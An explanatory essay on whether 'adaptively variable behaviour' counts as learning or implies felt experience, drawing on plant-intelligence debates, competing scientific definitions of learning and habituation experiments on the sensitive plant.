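# Adaptively variable behaviour as a criterion for learning and for experience

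## What do "adaptively variable behaviour" and "experience" mean?

Adaptively variable behaviour is behaviour that an individual changes during its lifetime in ways that tend to help it survive or reproduce. David Stenhouse used the phrase in his 1974 book *The Evolution of Intelligence* to describe intelligence in animals. Some biologists have since treated such behaviour as sufficient for intelligence and learning in any organism, including plants and single cells, which have no nervous system. A few also infer that the organism has experiences. Critics dispute both conclusions, sometimes for different reasons.

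Some of the disagreement is about evidence, such as whether a plant's response to a signal changes after repeated trials, but much of it is about words. "Intelligence", "behaviour", "learning" and "experience" all came into science from ordinary speech. Each has a narrow use and a wide one, so two botanists can agree on everything a plant did and still disagree about whether it learned.

### Stenhouse's definition

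Stenhouse's full definition of intelligence is "adaptively variable behavior within the lifetime of the individual", as quoted in *Plant Studies May Lead Us to Rethink the Concept of Behavior* (Cvrčková, Žárský and Markoš, 2016). The definition does not mention learning or feeling.

The wording makes more sense given that much of the writing on animal behaviour in the early 1970s centred on instinct, an inherited pattern of action that many authors took to be rigid. Trewavas (2026), in *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, recalls two critics of this view. Herbert Jennings, who studied protozoa, found that even their supposedly fixed reactions varied within wide limits. Daniel Lehrman attacked the account of instinct given by Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of the study of animal behaviour, and stressed learning and development instead. Everyone agreed that instincts were adaptive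 in an animal's normal surroundings, so variability, rather than adaptiveness, could separate intelligence from instinct.

Stenhouse also proposed that such behaviour, and the earliest animal intelligence, arose from a delay between the sense organs and the muscles. During the delay, the animal can assess a signal in the light of its past before responding. For example, a jay that once fell ill after eating a striped caterpillar can leave the next one alone. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, by contrast, the leg kicks at once, and the patient's past makes little difference. Stenhouse thought that the basis of intelligence lay in the assessment, and that the movement that follows only expresses it.

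The definition is broader than the mechanism. It requires only that behaviour vary usefully, whereas the mechanism involves a stored record of the past that bears on a present signal. An organism might therefore meet the definition without having anything like the pause that Stenhouse described, and applying his phrase to plants depends on this difference.

### How the phrase came to cover plants

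Anthony Trewavas, a plant scientist at the University of Edinburgh, applied Stenhouse's definition to plants. In a short piece in *Nature* in 2002, he argued that plants are intelligent if intelligence means adaptively variable behaviour during the life of the individual. He made a fuller, much-cited case in *Aspects of plant intelligence* in 2003. Some readers objected that Stenhouse had written about animals. In the 2026 sequel, Trewavas answers that the terms in the definition are generic, since every living thing has a lifetime and some probability of survival, and that the wording doesn't require a brain.

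The term "behaviour" does need stretching to cover plants, which rarely move in the way animals do. Trewavas (2016), in *Plant Intelligence*, explains that this is because a fairly rigid wall encases each plant cell and growth happens mostly at the tips of roots and shoots. He defines plant behaviour simply as the response to signals, which is usually visible as a change in growth or form, so growth and development count as behaviour. He later concedes that the plant and animal cases are, strictly speaking, not comparable, since plant behaviour is developmental while animal behaviour runs at the speed of nerves and muscles. This concession is awkward because his argument rests on one definition covering both.

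Researchers who study animal behaviour have tended to define behaviour differently. Cvrčková and colleagues discuss a 2009 survey in which Daniel Levitis and his co-authors collected about 25 definitions of behaviour from the biological literature and asked biologists which features mattered. The resulting consensus definition excludes responses "more easily understood as developmental changes". Under that definition, only a few unusual plant responses count as behaviour, such as the leaf folding of *Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant.

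Cvrčková and colleagues object that the survey included only two examples from plants, the movement of mature leaves in response to light and the closing of leaf pores. Respondents therefore never had to say whether a root growing around an obstacle is behaving. Biologists also don't insist on a sharp line between behaviour and physiology. If they did, they would have to exclude Pavlov's experiments on salivating dogs from the study of behaviour. Cvrčková and colleagues add that many scholars denied that plants have sexes until the early nineteenth century, partly because they assumed that sex required moving about. This analogy shows that an unstated assumption about movement can mislead people, but not that it has misled anyone about behaviour.

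They propose defining behaviour as the observable results of a living thing's "choices" in response to stimuli. By a choice they mean only that the organism takes one of at least two possible courses, and they deny that the word implies a mind or consciousness. A metabolic switch can count if its chance of flipping depends on both outside stimuli and the system's history. They would exclude development that follows a strict genetic plan, such as the early growth of an animal embryo. The proposal is coherent, but whether to adopt it is a decision about vocabulary, and no experiment on a plant could prove a narrower definition wrong.

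Trewavas also reads more into the phrase than it says. In the 2016 article he likens it to an older formula, "profiting from experience", which he takes from Jennings. To profit from experience, an organism has to learn something, recall the right memory later and use it to improve its fitness (its success in surviving and leaving offspring). Its behaviour then has to improve over the life cycle, not just change. The 2026 paper makes the requirement explicit by describing learning and memory as the basis of all intelligent behaviour, which rules out what biologists used to call instinct.

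Calvo, Gagliano and colleagues, including Trewavas, take up the general idea in *Plants are intelligent, here's how* (2019). They identify intelligent behaviour with individuals changing what they do under adverse or competitive conditions to improve their chances of survival.

Some plant scientists complain that "intelligence", used this way, means too little. Cvrčková, Lipavská and Žárský (2009), in *Plant intelligence*, observe that the concept remains loosely defined and that writers often use it as practically a synonym for Darwinian fitness, or as decoration. Trewavas's work gives this complaint some support. His 2016 article describes plants that master competition and stress faster or using fewer resources as fitter and, on that basis, more intelligent. *Plant intelligence dux* (Trewavas, 2024) calls intelligence a fundamental property of all life. If all organisms are intelligent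 because their ancestors survived, then calling a plant intelligent adds little to calling it alive.

The 2009 paper prefers a stricter definition than Stenhouse's. On this view, intelligence requires memory and learning, and memory requires more than storing a trace of a past event. A plant that responds well to its surroundings but retains nothing can count as intelligent under Stenhouse's definition, but not under the stricter one.

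### The phrase, part by part

The common example in this literature is a knotweed, *Polygonum cespitosum*. The biologist Sonia Sultan grew seedlings from inbred lines, which are genetically almost uniform, in dry soil, in shade and in good conditions. As Trewavas describes her results, the plants in dry soil grew far larger root systems and much smaller shoots, and the shaded plants grew leaves with a much greater area. Biologists call this phenotypic plasticity, the ability of one genotype to produce different forms, physiology or behaviour in different environments.

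Whether the knotweed shows *behaviour* depends on whether we use the word in its wide or narrow sense. A leaf that closes its pores as the air dries is a less disputed example, because it doesn't require growth.

*Variable* excludes a response that is the same in all circumstances. Darwin watched the tendrils of a climbing plant encounter holes in a post. When a hole was too small, the tendril moved on until it reached one of suitable size and depth. A tendril that pushed into the same hole regardless of its size and depth would be following a fixed pattern, even if that pattern usually worked.

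*Adaptive* behaviour raises the probability of survival without guaranteeing it, as when a zebra runs from a lion. Trewavas insists on using the word in this evolutionary sense, not as a synonym for "adjusting". A leaf that scorches in the sun has changed in response to its environment, but the change does not benefit the plant. This definition also makes him wary of laboratory results, since a growth chamber lacks most of the hazards that would show whether a response helps.

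The words *within the lifetime of the individual* exclude evolution. Suppose that an antibiotic kills most of the bacteria in a dish and the few resistant ones multiply. The population has become better suited to its surroundings, but no single bacterium need have changed, because the survivors could already have been resistant. On a strict reading, Stenhouse's definition also excludes some cases that interest Trewavas. He suggests that knotweed in dry soil may flower early and pass on to its seeds some adjustment to drought. If so, the benefit falls to the next generation.

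Even the word "individual" is hard to apply to plants. A strawberry plant grown from a single seed sends out runners that root and become separate plants. *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence* (2022) reports that what counts as an individual plant is still debated, and that some authors count the whole genet, meaning everything that comes from the same genetic source, as one individual.

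The knotweed does not fit this definition neatly. Sultan compares plants raised in different conditions and shows that one genotype can take several courses, which is what plasticity means. This does not by itself show that any one plant changed course. To show that, an experimenter would have to move a plant from sun to shade partway through its life and watch its new leaves. Even a plant that switched would not obviously have learned anything, because its new leaves might depend only on that week's light. Plasticity is therefore compatible with learning but is not the same thing.

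### Two senses of "experience"

The word "experience" in "profiting from experience" has two senses. In the thin sense, a system experiences an event if the event reaches it and gives it information, whether or not the system feels anything. A seedling that has been through a frost has experience of cold in this sense. In the full sense, experience is felt. There is something it is like to be the subject, in the expression that the philosopher Thomas Nagel made standard, as there is something it is like to have cold hands. Philosophers also call this phenomenal or primary consciousness. Sentience is the capacity for it, though some authors reserve that term for the capacity for feelings that are good or bad for the subject.

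Exposure to stimuli and felt experience don't always occur together. Photographic film is exposed to light and keeps a record of it, but nobody thinks the film feels the light. A dreamer has vivid felt experience while very little reaches the senses.

Scientists who write about learning often intend only exposure. The 2026 paper by Trewavas adopts a description of memory as the recording of experiences that can modify behaviour, and it applies that description to everything from bacteria sensing chemical gradients to human cognition. Nothing in such a description depends on bacteria having feelings. But the word brings its other sense along with it. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, three psychologists looking for a definition that works across disciplines, object that "experience" has connotations of awareness, although learning is possible without awareness. They speak of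 information from the environment instead. (How scientists should define learning is a dispute of its own.)

The sentence "the plant learned from experience" can seem to imply that plants feel if "experience" changes meaning partway through the argument. A botanist may write it to report that a plant met some stress and responded differently the next time. A reader may then reason that the plant had experiences, that whatever has experiences is a subject that feels, and that the plant therefore feels. The botanist means exposure, but the conclusion requires felt experience. If "experience" means exposure throughout, it is false that whatever has experiences feels, as the example of the photographic film shows. Reading it as felt experience from the start assumes the conclusion.

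This is a fault in the argument, but it does not show that the conclusion is false. The plant might still feel things, and someone might have better grounds for thinking so.

There are traces of the slide in Trewavas's 2016 article, where he quotes the geneticist Barbara McClintock. She proposed in her Nobel address that biologists study how a cell uses its knowledge of itself "in a thoughtful manner when challenged". Trewavas comments that a response to challenge is behaviour, that thoughtful responses are intelligent behaviour, and that they contain the implication of consciousness. The definition of intelligence he uses elsewhere in the article does not support this last claim. Consciousness does not follow if "thoughtful" means only "adaptively variable", and if it means more, the cell's behaviour does not establish that the cell is thoughtful.

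Defenders of plant intelligence often avoid inferring that plants are conscious. In his 2026 paper, Trewavas holds that biological purpose, by which he means goal-directed behaviour, does not imply conscious control. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (2026) separates three terms that others conflate: cognition, which covers the processing of biologically relevant information; intelligence, which is flexible problem solving where more than one response is available; and phenomenal consciousness, which neither of the other two implies. Not everyone who calls plants intelligent is therefore claiming that they feel, though some people do argue that plants are conscious.

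### The basic kinds of learning

Experimenters usually test for learning of a particular kind, and three kinds come up constantly.

In habituation, a response weakens when a harmless stimulus is repeated, for reasons other than fatigue or sensory adaptation (a loss of sensitivity in the sense organ itself). For example, a snail pulls into its shell at the first tap but barely withdraws by the twentieth. To check whether the snail is just tired, an experimenter can apply a different stimulus, such as a flash of light, and tap again. If the full withdrawal returns, which is called dishabituation, fatigue is a poor explanation for the weakened response.

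Classical conditioning is learning that one stimulus predicts another. Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal that regularly preceded food. In operant conditioning, also called instrumental learning, an animal changes its behaviour because of the consequences. For example, a rat presses a lever more often once pressing has produced food. Psychologists call both associative learning, because the animal connects two events, or an action and its result. Habituation is non-associative because it involves a single stimulus.

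These definitions don't require a brain of any size or a report from the subject. Trewavas cites work showing that the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, learns both associatively and non-associatively. An experimenter establishes habituation or conditioning by controlling what reaches the animal and recording what it does. Pavlov's dogs very likely felt hunger, but the count of saliva drops would be equally good evidence of conditioning if the dogs had felt nothing. All three definitions use "experience" to mean exposure.

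### Four questions

Knotweed makes it hard to say whether adaptively variable behaviour is enough for learning. Its leaves suit the light it grows in, but the plant may keep no record of anything. Anyone who thinks such behaviour is enough has to accept a good deal of ordinary plant growth as learning, while anyone who disagrees has to say what else learning requires.

Learning may not require adaptively variable behaviour. A woman may memorise a telephone number and never dial it, so that she learns without any change in behaviour that an observer could see. A child bitten by a dog may avoid all dogs for life, a change in behaviour that brings no benefit and so is hardly adaptive.

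If learning by definition involves felt experience, nobody can say that a plant or a cell has learned until they have settled whether it feels, and citing its learning as proof of feeling is circular.

Learning could be evidence of felt experience even if it does not involve experience by definition. A fever is not by definition an infection, but doctors reasonably treat it as a sign of one because they have found the two together in many patients and know something of how infection produces fever. Anyone who treats learning as a marker of experience, meaning an observable feature that makes felt experience more probable, needs a comparable reason to think the two go together, and needs to say whether that reason applies to a habituating snail as well as to a person.

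## Should learning be defined by changed behaviour or by experience?

Trewavas holds that the kind of behaviour Stenhouse described depends on learning, so the definition of learning partly determines whether he is right about plants. Scientists who study learning don't agree on one. *Embracing multiple definitions of learning* (Barron, Hebets and colleagues, 2015) surveys definitions from psychology, neuroscience, machine learning and behavioural ecology (the study of how behaviour affects survival and reproduction). Trewavas counts 58 definitions in the survey. Several of the textbooks surveyed don't define learning, and explain habituation or conditioning instead.

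In *An Inconvenient Truth*, Abramson and Wells (2018) name the inconsistent use of basic terms as one of two problems that researchers must fix before the study of invertebrate learning can make lasting progress.

### Four kinds of definition

The simplest proposal is that learning is a change in behaviour. Its best-known advocate is the behaviourist B. F. Skinner (1938, 1950). Researchers usually judge whether an animal has learned by watching what it does, and Skinner argued that they may as well define learning as the change they see and stop speculating about hidden processes. In *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (1950), he objected to theories of learning more generally. In a passage in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* (1999), he complains that theories about intervening neural, mental or conceptual steps often discourage researchers from looking for the variables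 that matter.

The psychologist Jan De Houwer, with Dermot Barnes-Holmes and Agnes Moors, refined this proposal in 2013, defining learning as changes in an organism's behaviour that result from regularities in its environment. A regularity is anything more than one stimulus at one moment. Habituation can result from a repeated tap, classical conditioning from a tone that comes with food, and operant conditioning from a lever press that produces food.

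De Houwer's main reason is that an experimenter can check such a claim without knowing what goes on inside the learner. For example, a newborn baby closes its hand when something touches the palm, and this reflex later disappears. The baby has learned if the reflex disappears because the palm has been touched many times, but not if it disappears only because the brain has matured. In principle, an experimenter could find out which explanation is right by varying the number of touches.

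The definition also separates learning from the theories that explain it. Early theorists thought that in classical conditioning a response moves from one stimulus to another. As Barron and colleagues recount, researchers now think the animal learns how the two stimuli are related. If the old theory had been part of the definition, its failure would have implied that classical conditioning had never occurred.

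Biologists who model evolution often define learning as changed behaviour too, because they care about its effects on fitness, not how nerves produce it. Some of their models treat a bird learning songs from its peers simply as plasticity within a generation. This simplification is reasonable in a model, but it removes the distinction between learning and plasticity that makes the knotweed a hard case.

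A second group of definitions adds that the change must be adaptive. W. H. Thorpe, who studied animal behaviour, described learning in 1943 as the process within an organism that produces adaptive change in individual behaviour as a result of experience. In 1951 he added that changes caused by fatigue, sensory adaptation, maturation or injury don't count. The psychologist Robert Rescorla wrote in 1988 that when an organism learns, it benefits from experience, so that its later behaviour is better adapted to its environment.

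These two definitions are the closest to Stenhouse's phrase, although both include experience and his does not. They are also unusual in requiring behaviour to become better adapted. Machine-learning definitions often mention improved performance, but only a few of the others in the survey have this requirement.

Michael Domjan, who wrote a standard textbook, defines learning as an enduring change in an animal's internal mechanisms of behaviour that involves particular stimuli or responses and results from earlier experience with them or with similar ones. He argues that behaviour can change for many reasons other than learning, such as hunger, tiredness or a damaged muscle, and that it is difficult to work out how much each contributes. S. J. Lachman similarly argued in 1997 that textbooks had confused learning, which is a process, with the changed behaviour it produces.

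This approach only works if researchers can find the mechanism. They have done so for a few simple reflexes in animals such as sea slugs, but for most learning in most animals they don't know exactly what changes. In practice they go back to watching behaviour, which the definition was supposed to improve on.

Barron and colleagues propose an "umbrella concept" for all these fields, defining learning as "the processing of information derived from experience to update system properties". On this view, changes in behaviour or nerve cells can reveal learning but are not learning itself. They don't require mental states or neurons, and they accept that machines and reflex arcs can learn. They compare "learning" to "gene" and "fitness", which also have different working definitions in different fields. Trewavas adopts the definition for plants.

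Lövdén and colleagues think that defining learning as the processing of information is too vague. Much ordinary growth would count as learning, since genes that switch on as an embryo develops also process information of a kind. They add that it is hard to decide when information is new, and that a learner can keep learning from the same information. Their own definition restricts learning to information from the system's environment, and requires the system to change in a way that alters both what it could do and how it reacts to that information. For example, somebody who has learned that Paris is the capital of France reacts differently when they hear it again.

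This last requirement is useful because, unlike Stenhouse's phrase, it calls for a comparison between two encounters with the same thing.

### Why useful variation is not enough

Behaviour can change within an individual's lifetime in ways that few people would attribute entirely to learning. A runner slows down towards the end of a race because her muscles are tired. A child of two walks better than a child of one, partly because its legs and nervous system have matured. Domjan gives the example of a person who sprains an ankle and walks more slowly afterwards.

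Adding the word "adaptive" doesn't exclude these cases. Limping takes weight off an injured joint and helps it heal. Slowing down can protect an exhausted runner from collapse, and walking well is useful to a child. All three fit Stenhouse's description of adaptively variable behaviour at least as well as a dog's salivation does.

Domjan's definition handles the sprained ankle better because it requires the change to involve particular stimuli or responses. A man with a sprained ankle limps on grass, on stairs and in the street where he fell. If he has also learned something from the fall, he might avoid that street, or tread carefully only where there is ice. An observer can see this difference without knowing which nerves or ligaments are involved.

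Behaviour can also be variable and adaptive without involving learning when it is a response to a stimulus that is still present, as the knotweed's may be. A person who shivers in a cold room is behaving adaptively, but nothing from the past needs to influence the shivering. If it stops when the person moves to a warm room, we have no reason to think they learned anything from the cold.

Persistence alone doesn't show that a change is learning either. A leaf that formed in the shade keeps its shape after the plant is moved into the sun, just as a scar remains after a wound has healed. To distinguish such a lasting effect from learning, we would need to know whether the plant now responds differently to the same signal, the requirement that Lövdén's group adds.

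### Learning that brings no visible or useful change

Behaviour can also stay the same while an animal learns. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik reported an experiment in which rats explored a maze without food. The rats showed little sign of having learned the route. Once the experimenters put food in the maze, the rats found their way to it more readily than they could have without the earlier visits. Psychologists call this latent learning. They usually conclude that the rats learned the route during the first visits and used what they knew once there was food to reach.

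Latent learning counts against a definition that requires an immediate change in behaviour, but De Houwer's definition allows any delay between the earlier visits to the maze and the later change they caused. It does imply that nobody can say a rat has learned until its behaviour has changed at least once. If a rat died the day before the food arrived, De Houwer would have no grounds for saying that it had learned the maze, whereas Domjan could say that it had and that its brain contained the evidence.

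Lövdén and colleagues reply that learning changes the range of things a system could do, whether or not it does them. The rat that died could have found the food. They admit that critics find the idea of potential behaviour vague, but they regard measuring it as a separate problem. This seems reasonable, but it means that their definition, like Domjan's, goes beyond anything an observer has seen.

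The requirement that learning be adaptive is harder to defend. The child who avoids all dogs after a bite is one counterexample. Another is a gambler who once won after blowing on his dice and may blow on them for the next 20 years. The habit doesn't improve his chances, and it might keep him gambling. If we said that neither of them had learned anything, we would need another name for what happened to them, even though other people learn to avoid hot stoves through the same process.

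A defender of Thorpe or Rescorla could reply that the capacity to learn is adaptive, even though it sometimes produces bad results. Animals that quickly come to fear whatever hurt them probably survive more often than animals that don't, although a few develop phobias as a result. This plausibly explains why learning evolved, but the capacity to form scars is adaptive in the same sense. Calling a capacity adaptive in this sense describes its history and doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular change in behaviour is learned.

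The requirement would also be hard to apply. Whether an action is adaptive depends on its effect on survival or reproduction, and an experimenter who trains a rat to press a lever doesn't measure either. De Houwer describes learning as the adaptation of an individual to its environment, but he doesn't require the change to benefit the individual, so on his view the phobia and the gambler's habit are both learned.

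### What "experience" contributes

The survey quotes about 50 different wordings, and about 30 of them use the word "experience". The proportion varies a good deal between fields. It is 11 of 13 in behavioural ecology but only one of six in machine learning. None of the wordings defines experience. Barron and colleagues say that scientific definitions of experience are rare, and that the few they know of repeat the weaknesses of definitions of learning.

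In the thin sense, where experience means exposure, the word is useful for distinguishing learning from maturation. If a bird sings its species' song perfectly without ever having heard another bird, at least the song's pattern has matured. If the bird sings properly only after hearing an adult, it has learned from exposure.

Exposure alone is still not enough to define learning. A person who hears a loud bang jumps, and a moment later carries on as before. The noise reached her, gave her information, and changed what she did, yet we wouldn't normally say she had learned to jump. The sprained ankle is a similar case, because the walker was also exposed to the fall that caused it.

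De Houwer excludes the bang by requiring a regularity, since a single stimulus at a single moment isn't one. But he also counts two stimuli that occur together as a regularity, to allow for learning in a single trial, as when an animal eats something, falls ill and never touches that food again. This makes the exclusion less clear, because a bang always happens somewhere. If the person avoids that street afterwards, we can say that she has connected the noise with the place. The original event would have been the same if she had carried on as before, so the two cases differ in whether it has a lasting effect on how she responds to something.

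Some definitions try to strengthen the condition by requiring the organism to *perceive* the event. Lachman objected that this blurs the line between detecting something and thinking about it. The problem is worse for animal researchers, because they often assume mental states they haven't tested for. Barron and colleagues therefore suggest treating experience as a source of information, with no mental events implied.

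Barron and colleagues also don't think a researcher has to know what an animal has experienced before saying it has learned. In the wild, it is often unclear which events an animal noticed or what it took from them. Some authors therefore write "experience-dependence" or "behavioural plasticity" instead of "learning". Barron and colleagues consider this a mistake because it splits up the discussion of phenomena that clearly belong together. Their advice suits field biologists, who may never find out why a bird abandoned a feeding site. It is less suited to the debate about plants, which is often about whether a change was learned or was some other kind of plasticity. Using one word for both would hide that disagreement.

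### Should the experience be felt?

If "experience" in the definition meant felt experience, a computer program could not learn unless it had feelings. Machine learning would need a new name, but that is a minor problem. Biology would have a more serious one, because before saying that a snail had habituated to a tap, experimenters would have to find out whether the snail felt it, and there is no agreed way to do that.

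Defining learning by experience would also mean that nobody can learn anything without feeling it, although psychologists have argued for decades about how often people learn without awareness. A definition shouldn't settle such a question, because no experiment could then answer it.

Scientific definitions of learning rarely require felt experience explicitly. The requirement is usually implied by other words. The dictionary definition that Lövdén and colleagues quote, for example, refers to acquiring "knowledge or skills through study, experience, or being taught", and we ordinarily think of students as conscious. The psychologist Jeanne Ormrod describes learning as a long-term change in "mental representations or associations", which comes closer to requiring a mind, although many psychologists believe that mental representations can be unconscious.

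*Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (Taiz, Alkon and colleagues, 2019) accuses "plant neurobiologists" of overlooking how complex a brain had to become before consciousness could emerge. We might expect critics who argue this to insist on the stronger meaning of "learning", in which it refers to something conscious, and to say that botanists should not use the word for plants.

But Lincoln Taiz's objections to the learning experiments do not depend on whether plants have experiences. In *Plants don't think, they grow* (2019), he argues that one experiment on the sensitive plant did not definitively rule out sensory adaptation, "which doesn't involve learning", and that related experiments on peas lacked sufficient controls. Thorpe could have made the same objections, and they would apply equally to an experiment on a snail. A researcher can answer them with a better experiment.

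According to the news site Mongabay, Taiz and his co-authors also describe what the plants did as an adaptive response, as an alternative to the claim that plants learn. Trewavas holds that adaptive responses make plants intelligent and that these responses are based on learning. Both sides can therefore call the same plant's behaviour an adaptive response and still disagree about whether the plant learned.

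Monica Gagliano, the ecologist who led the experiments, replied that scientists can't simply apply criteria for animal consciousness to plants. This may be a fair point about consciousness, but it doesn't address sensory adaptation, which would be a problem for her claim about learning even if plants were conscious.

David Booth, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, objects that people on both sides of the debate over whether plants are sentient admit that "feelings", "behaviour" and "cognition" are ambiguous, but still use these words without the criteria that experimental psychologists have developed. Such criteria exist for "learning", at least, and they don't include feeling.

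### Five cases

Of the machine learning definitions in the survey, only the one in Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning* uses the word "experience". Mitchell says that a program learns from experience *E* if its performance at a class of tasks *T*, as measured by *P*, improves with *E*. For a spam filter, *T* is sorting messages, *P* might be the proportion that it sorts correctly, and *E* is a collection of messages that people have already labelled, so "experience" here means data. The programmer chooses *P*, so the improvement is in whatever the programmer cares about and need not help the program.

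The table applies five definitions to such a filter and to four other cases. The first definition uses De Houwer's wide sense of behaviour, which covers any observable response of an organism but not its physical make-up. The last requires felt experience as well as a lasting change.

| Case | Behaviour changed by regularities | Adaptive change in behaviour through experience | Lasting change in the mechanisms of behaviour | System updated from information | Lasting change through felt experience |
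|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary thermostat | No. It treats a cold room today as it did last year. | No. Past readings don't improve what it does. | No. Its mechanism stays the same. | Unclear. Each reading can flip the switch, which may or may not count as an update. | No. Nothing lasting changes, and we have no reason to think it feels cold. |
| Tanned skin | Only if burning counts as a response. Repeated sun makes the skin burn less. | No. A tan gives some protection, but darkening is not behaviour in the ordinary sense. | No. Pigment does not control behaviour. | Unclear. Sunlight may be information or merely a cause of damage. | No. Skin darkens whether or not its owner feels the sun. |
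| A vaccinated immune system | Yes after several doses, if making antibodies is a response. A single dose is harder to class as a regularity. | Only if making antibodies is behaviour. The change is useful and follows exposure. | Only if making antibodies is behaviour. The change in the cells can last for years. | Yes. The cells keep information about a particular germ. | No. The patient feels the needle, but the cells would change anyway. |
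| A spam filter | Yes, once the definition covers machines. Labelled messages change how it sorts. | No. It gets better at a task, but it is not an organism with a life to protect. | Yes, if sorting is behaviour. Its stored settings change. | Yes. The labelled messages update its settings. | No, unless the program feels something. |
| A conditioned dog | Yes. Pairing a signal with food changes when the dog salivates. | Yes, if salivating early helps it to digest the food. | Yes. The pairings leave a lasting connection between signal and food. | Yes. The pairings carry information about when food will come. | Probably. Dogs very likely feel, but the saliva does not show it. |

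Only the dog meets every definition, though whether it meets one of them depends on digestion, and whether it meets another depends on something the experiment doesn't measure.

The thermostat is a slightly harder case than the table suggests. Many thermostats switch the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one, so that they don't keep clicking on and off. Between those temperatures, whether the heating is on depends on whether the room has been warming or cooling. The device therefore keeps a trace of its recent past that affects what it does. This meets the demand that the past make a difference to the present, but the rule the thermostat follows doesn't change, and few people would call it learning. A thermostat that detected when its owner usually came home, and began to heat the house beforehand, would be a much better candidate.

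By Lövdén and colleagues' standard, a suntan may count as learning, which most people would surely find strange. They conclude that if a system reacts differently the next time it meets the same hormone, most people would call the new reaction learned. Tanned skin likewise reacts differently the next time it meets the same sunlight. They could reply that sunlight on skin isn't information, but they leave each discipline to define "information", and a biologist might well say that ultraviolet light signals a risk of damage.

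The vaccinated immune system is a stronger candidate for learning. It responds to a particular germ, retains something specific about it, and responds faster when it meets it again. Trewavas lists immune intelligence among the kinds of intelligence that depend on learning and memory. Someone who denies that this is learning has to argue that an immune response isn't behaviour, or else require a nervous system, as some of the neuroscientists and ecologists in the survey do.

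De Houwer has since widened his definition with Sean Hughes, and *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups* (2023) applies it to all the systems in the title. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research* gives robots and schools of fish as examples. "Response" may be the wrong word when the learner isn't an organism, and *Machine Psychology* explains that De Houwer and Hughes speak of a "state transition" instead. A rat that stops exploring its cage and presses a lever has made a state transition, and so has a program that moves from one state to another. This makes it easier to compare a program with a dog, but it also makes learning less impressive, since it is not very surprising that a plant can learn if genes can.

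### Which disagreements affect the experiments

Some of these disputes are about words. Two doctors can agree about every antibody in a vaccinated patient and still disagree about whether the immune system has learned. No blood test would settle this, because both doctors expect the same results.

The dispute about latent learning is mostly of this kind too. Domjan would say that the rats learned when they explored the maze. De Houwer would wait until they found the food before saying so. Both would run the same experiment, comparing rats that had explored the maze beforehand with rats that had not. The difference could matter if an experimenter trained an animal and then prevented it from moving, since changes in its nerve cells might be the only evidence of learning. But De Houwer counts observable electrical activity in the brain as behaviour, so he could accept some of that evidence.

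Other disagreements change what an experimenter has to do. Showing that shaded knotweed grows larger leaves than knotweed in the sun is enough if all useful variation counts as learning. But if learning requires an effect of the past, the experimenter would also have to move plants from both groups into the same light, give them the same signal, and show that the two groups respond differently. They would then have to rule out that the shaded plants respond differently only because they still have large leaves.

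An experimenter who claims a particular kind of learning also has to identify which regularity caused the change. Suppose a dog salivates at a light after the light has repeatedly come before food. The meals alone might have made it more likely to salivate at anything. A second dog should therefore get the same number of lights and meals, but at unrelated times. If only the first dog salivates at the light, the pairing caused the change. Critics of experiments on plants and cells often ask for a control like this one.

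If learning also required the change to be adaptive, an experimenter would have to compare animals that changed their behaviour with animals that didn't, and show that the first group survived longer or left more offspring. Few people would say that Pavlov needed such evidence to claim that his dogs had learned.

If the definition of learning requires felt experience, it is unclear how the experimenter should test for it. A second dog can control for the effect of repeated meals, but no dog is known to learn in the same way and feel nothing, and we would not know how to check a claim that one did.

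## Do plants and single cells learn?

A potted sensitive plant folds its leaves when dropped a short distance, but after several drops it stops folding them. The plant may have habituated, its leaves may be exhausted, or whatever detects the fall may have become less sensitive. The leaves look the same in all three cases, so most of the dispute over learning in plants and single cells is about which comparisons the experimenters made and whether others have replicated the results.

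### Ruling out other explanations

Dishabituation, as with the snail and the flash of light, is the traditional test for exhaustion, but experimenters more often test whether the change is specific to one stimulus. If the plant ignores a drop but still folds when shaken, its leaves still work. This doesn't by itself show that the plant has learned, because a sense organ can also adapt to one stimulus and not to others. A person who works in a bakery may stop smelling the bread but still smell smoke, partly because some receptors in the nose respond less.

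Testing again after a delay helps rule out sensory adaptation, which usually wears off within seconds or minutes and so is a poor explanation for a response that is still weak a week later. But the effects of growth and damage can also last for weeks, so an experimenter has to rule these out separately.

Conditioning experiments need an unpaired group, like the dog that received lights and meals at unrelated times. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* repeats a classic experiment pairing light with electric shock. The unpaired group is especially important here because repeated shocks can make a worm react more strongly to everything, which psychologists call sensitisation. If the unpaired worms also come to react to the light, sensitisation is probably the reason.

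The classic procedure failed to condition the flatworms, even though they have brains. A failed experiment therefore doesn't show that a species can't learn, since the experimenters may have chosen the wrong signal or timing.

Reversing the order of the stimuli is another useful control. A bell predicts food if it rings before dinner, but not if it rings after. If a dog salivates just as much to a bell that rings after dinner, the dog probably hasn't learned to use the bell as a predictor.

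Finally, the person who records the results shouldn't know which treatment each plant or cell received. Someone who hopes a seedling will turn left may count a slight bend as a turn.

### Habituation in the sensitive plant

Botanists have known for more than a century that *Mimosa pudica* responds less and less to repeated touch. Gagliano, with Michael Renton, Martial Depczynski and Stefano Mancuso, tested this more systematically in *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower in environments where it matters* (2014). They dropped 56 potted plants 15 centimetres onto a soft base, 60 times per session, five seconds apart. Some plants began to reopen their leaves after four to six drops, and by the end of training the leaves stayed open.

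The researchers kept some plants in bright light and others in dim light. Folded leaves collect less light, so unnecessary folding should harm a plant more when light is scarce. As expected, the plants in dim light habituated more strongly, and the effect lasted longer. After almost a month without being dropped, some plants still did not respond to a drop.

When the experimenters shook the habituated plants instead of dropping them, the leaves folded. This rules out exhaustion but not sensory adaptation, since shaking may stimulate different cells, or the same cells more strongly. Folding in response to the shake is also stimulus specificity, not dishabituation, which would require the leaves to fold again at the next *drop*. The psychologist Robert Biegler argued in 2018 that the evidence for habituation was insufficient, and Taiz made a similar complaint.

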